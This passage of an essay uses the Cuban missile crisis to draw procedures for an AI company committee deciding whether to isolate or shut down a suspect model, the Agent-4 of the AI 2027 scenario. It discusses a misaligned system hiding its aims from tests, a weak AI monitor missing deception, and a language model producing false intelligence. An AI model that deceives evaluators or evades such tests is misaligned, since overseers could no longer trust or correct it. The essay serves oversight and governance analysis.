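Dividing the advisers into a blockade group and an air-strike group was useful because each group had members who believed in its plan and both worked from the same photographs. The president, who would make the decision, stayed away.

A laboratory could easily find people for both sides, since its safety researchers and product managers often want different things. Equal access is harder to arrange. The group arguing for a shutdown would need the same test results, computing power and time with the system as the group arguing against one. Outside evaluators could join the group arguing for a shutdown, because they have less to lose by displeasing the chief executive. Neither group should use the suspect system to write its paper.

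A company could also copy the Pentagon, which had Admiral Anderson plan a blockade he disliked. It could ask the engineer who most fears the cost of a shutdown to plan one, and that engineer would probably find practical problems that the shutdown's supporters had missed.

### The feared consequence

If Gibson is right, the ExComm mostly stopped discussing its worst fear, that it might have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire. This did not bias the choice much, because an immediate air strike carried some of the same danger.

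An AI committee that stopped mentioning the worst fear about a misaligned system would probably drift towards carrying on, because that fear applies mainly to continued use. Members would also have money and prestige to lose by raising it.

One remedy is to require each group to write out how its plan would unfold, up to a point where something goes badly wrong, and then say what the committee would do next. McNamara's "Then you talk" would not meet this requirement. The exercise should also cover the dangers of stopping, such as a less careful rival taking the lead.

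Gibson's worry that full honesty could paralyse a leader is reasonable when all the options look catastrophic, as they did to Kennedy. It applies less to an AI committee that can isolate the system for a week, because that committee has at least one option that does not look catastrophic.

### A private line, and room to retreat

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked Siobhan Kennedy what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up should help in such cases. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told her that mistrust makes such an incident more dangerous, because nobody would know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had acted deliberately.

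Washington had the same doubt about the missile that hit Major Anderson's plane in 1962, so the case for a quick private line carries over.

Convincing a rival that an AI system's attack was an accident is harder, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The government might have to share records of what the system did. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Rivals would find it easier to agree on what evidence to exchange before an incident than during one.

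Khrushchev also needed something to show for his retreat, and Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba gave him that. An AI pause that left China permanently behind would offer Beijing nothing comparable. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, blame its failure on the Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance.

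Chinese suspicion of American warnings is therefore a practical obstacle. Siobhan Kennedy reports that the Chinese consider talk of human extinction self-serving and an attempt to hold China back, particularly since Dario Amodei of Anthropic paired his latest warning with a plea to keep restricting chip sales to China. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, thinks the warning should be taken seriously but not used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

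Chief executives may also need a way to back down without losing face. One who has promised investors a new model could find it easier to stop at the request of an outside evaluator than to admit that the company's critics were right. U Thant's appeal gave Khrushchev roughly this kind of help.

### What was different in 1962

Kennedy had to answer to voters and Congress, whereas an AI company's leaders answer to directors and investors, who would lose money directly from a pause. Most of the people at risk have no say. An article in War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and notes that members of Congress have tried to limit that power. The comparison is fair about how concentrated the power is, but nobody elected the executives. The article also locates the harm in people's misuse of released models, which leaves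 out attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Commercial interests can also make caution look suspicious. When AI companies asked for regulation in September, Vice President Vance called the request a Trojan horse, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

Several developers may also face the same decision at once. Ferguson counts around five leading American companies, besides their Chinese competitors. If five companies have equally dangerous systems, and each committee has an independent 90 per cent chance of deciding to stop, the chance that all five stop is about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Better procedures at one company would barely change this. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and the calculation supports at least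 their point about urgency.

Kennedy's threats and concessions worked on Khrushchev because he also wanted to survive and would have lost everything in a nuclear war. The columnist Andreas Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Cold War reasoning fails for AI. The scorpions in a bottle, the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken all assume human players, and an AI system may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. A committee could still bargain with the executives and governments that control rival systems, since they have as much to lose as anyone, but it would have to rely on control when dealing with the system itself.

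Soviet crews could camouflage a missile site, but Kennedy's evidence came from photographs that the Americans took and interpreted themselves. An AI committee, however, may learn about one AI system mainly through another, which could be mistaken or share the first one's aims.

An AI-written report has already caused a military scare. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring of 2026 to produce false intelligence that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Kluth recommends always keeping a human in the loop, but the analyst's involvement did not prevent this scare. A committee would also need someone to trace claims, whether alarming or comforting, back to evidence not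 written by an AI system.

Finally, the missile trade would be hard to repeat. The Jupiters were large missiles at known bases, so Moscow could hope to see whether they had gone. A slowdown in training a model would be much harder to observe. Even nuclear agreements stalled over how to check compliance. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban could be summed up by the number of inspections allowed each year. Enforcement would also be difficult, because neither side could complain publicly about a broken promise without revealing the secret deal. Between competing companies, a secret agreement to slow down might also be illegal.

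### How far these differences count

The ExComm agreed on a first move without agreeing on the next one, overlooked nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion, and depended on an opponent who gave way. Its admirers can still fairly argue that the first move was better than the air strike most members initially favored. This supports copying particular procedures, each for its own reason, but not expecting the same result.

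Critics of the comparison are right that uranium is easier to count than software and that governments, not companies, built the bomb. Participants in an expert workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also made the second point, and added that no international mechanisms for governing AI yet existed. These are good objections to copying nuclear treaties, but they are much weaker against asking a committee to hear its opponents before it does something irreversible, which would be sensible whatever the technology. Kluth's objection does the most damage to the committee lessons, because two of them, the private line and the room to retreat, assume an opponent who can be persuaded.

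### Kennedy's odds and the odds of AI catastrophe

Kennedy's odds of "between one out of three and even" are similar to those people now give for an AI catastrophe. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Elon Musk sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of robots killing everyone. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of human extinction at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Biddle adds that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gives odds of over 10 per cent.

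The resemblance is mostly superficial. Kennedy was looking back on a thirteen-day crisis and probably meant some kind of war. The AI figures are forecasts of extinction, reported without a date, and Hinton openly uses his to say that he doesn't know. Like Kennedy, though, Musk was partly predicting his own decisions, because he runs an AI company.

A committee can't decide what to do from either kind of number. Even if the members knew that the risk of extinction from AI was exactly 10 per cent, they would still need to know whether their decision would raise or lower it. If shelving one model lowered the risk to 9.9 per cent, that would save eight million lives on average out of a world population of eight billion, and almost any commercial loss would be worth accepting. But if shelving it let a more reckless company take the lead, the risk might rise to 10.1 per cent, and the same decision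 would cause eight million more deaths on average.

In 1962 the Joint Chiefs and McNamara also disagreed about which option was more dangerous, but they could argue from evidence about sorties, launchers and Khrushchev's past behaviour. A committee dealing with a suspect AI system has much less evidence, so it should put a high value on options that produce more.

### Working through the imagined committee's choice

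The table applies four procedures to the committee in *AI 2027* just before it votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 with the chief executive's quick fixes. The ExComm followed some of these procedures better than others.

| Procedure | What it would change | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a step that can be undone | The members vote on isolating Agent-4 for two weeks, not on keeping or scrapping it | The company could lose two weeks of its two-month lead |
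| Have rival groups write and attack both plans | The chief executive has to defend his fixes openly instead of posing as neutral | Neither group has decisive evidence |
| Follow each plan to its worst ending | Supporters of the fixes must say how they would tell a cured system from one that hides its aims better | There may be no reliable way to tell |
| Send Beijing a private message | China learns why the company has paused and could offer a pause in return | The message reveals a weakness, and neither side can check the other |

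The two weeks are worth their cost only if the committee learns something from them. Suppose the members are 30 per cent confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Researchers will question isolated copies and compare their answers. They expect this test to expose a misaligned system 80 per cent of the time and to accuse a sound one wrongly 10 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

If the copies fail the test, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that Agent-4 is misaligned:

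(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77 per cent.

If they pass, the probability is:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9 per cent.

A failed test would probably settle the matter, but a pass could still leave the committee divided. If members agreed that the remaining risk was between 5 and 10 per cent, one who would accept any risk below 10 per cent would vote to bring Agent-4 back, while one who wanted the risk below 5 per cent would vote to keep Agent-4 isolated. Kennedy's advisers left their next step open in much the same way. The committee would do better to agree on a threshold before the test, when nobody knows which side the result will favour.

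The answer also depends on who runs the test. If the researchers leave it to an older AI system that misses most deception, the test might expose a misaligned Agent-4 only 20 per cent of the time. A pass would then lower the probability of misalignment only from 30 to about 28 per cent, and the company would have used two weeks of its lead to learn almost nothing.

The procedures of 1962 also can't supply a way to break a tie. The ExComm only advised Kennedy, who could keep an option alive when most members opposed it. The imagined committee decides by vote, so five members with the lower threshold and five with the higher one would deadlock after a pass. The members could agree beforehand that Agent-4 stays isolated unless a majority votes to resume, although anyone who fears DeepCent more than Agent-4 would have good reason to resist that rule.
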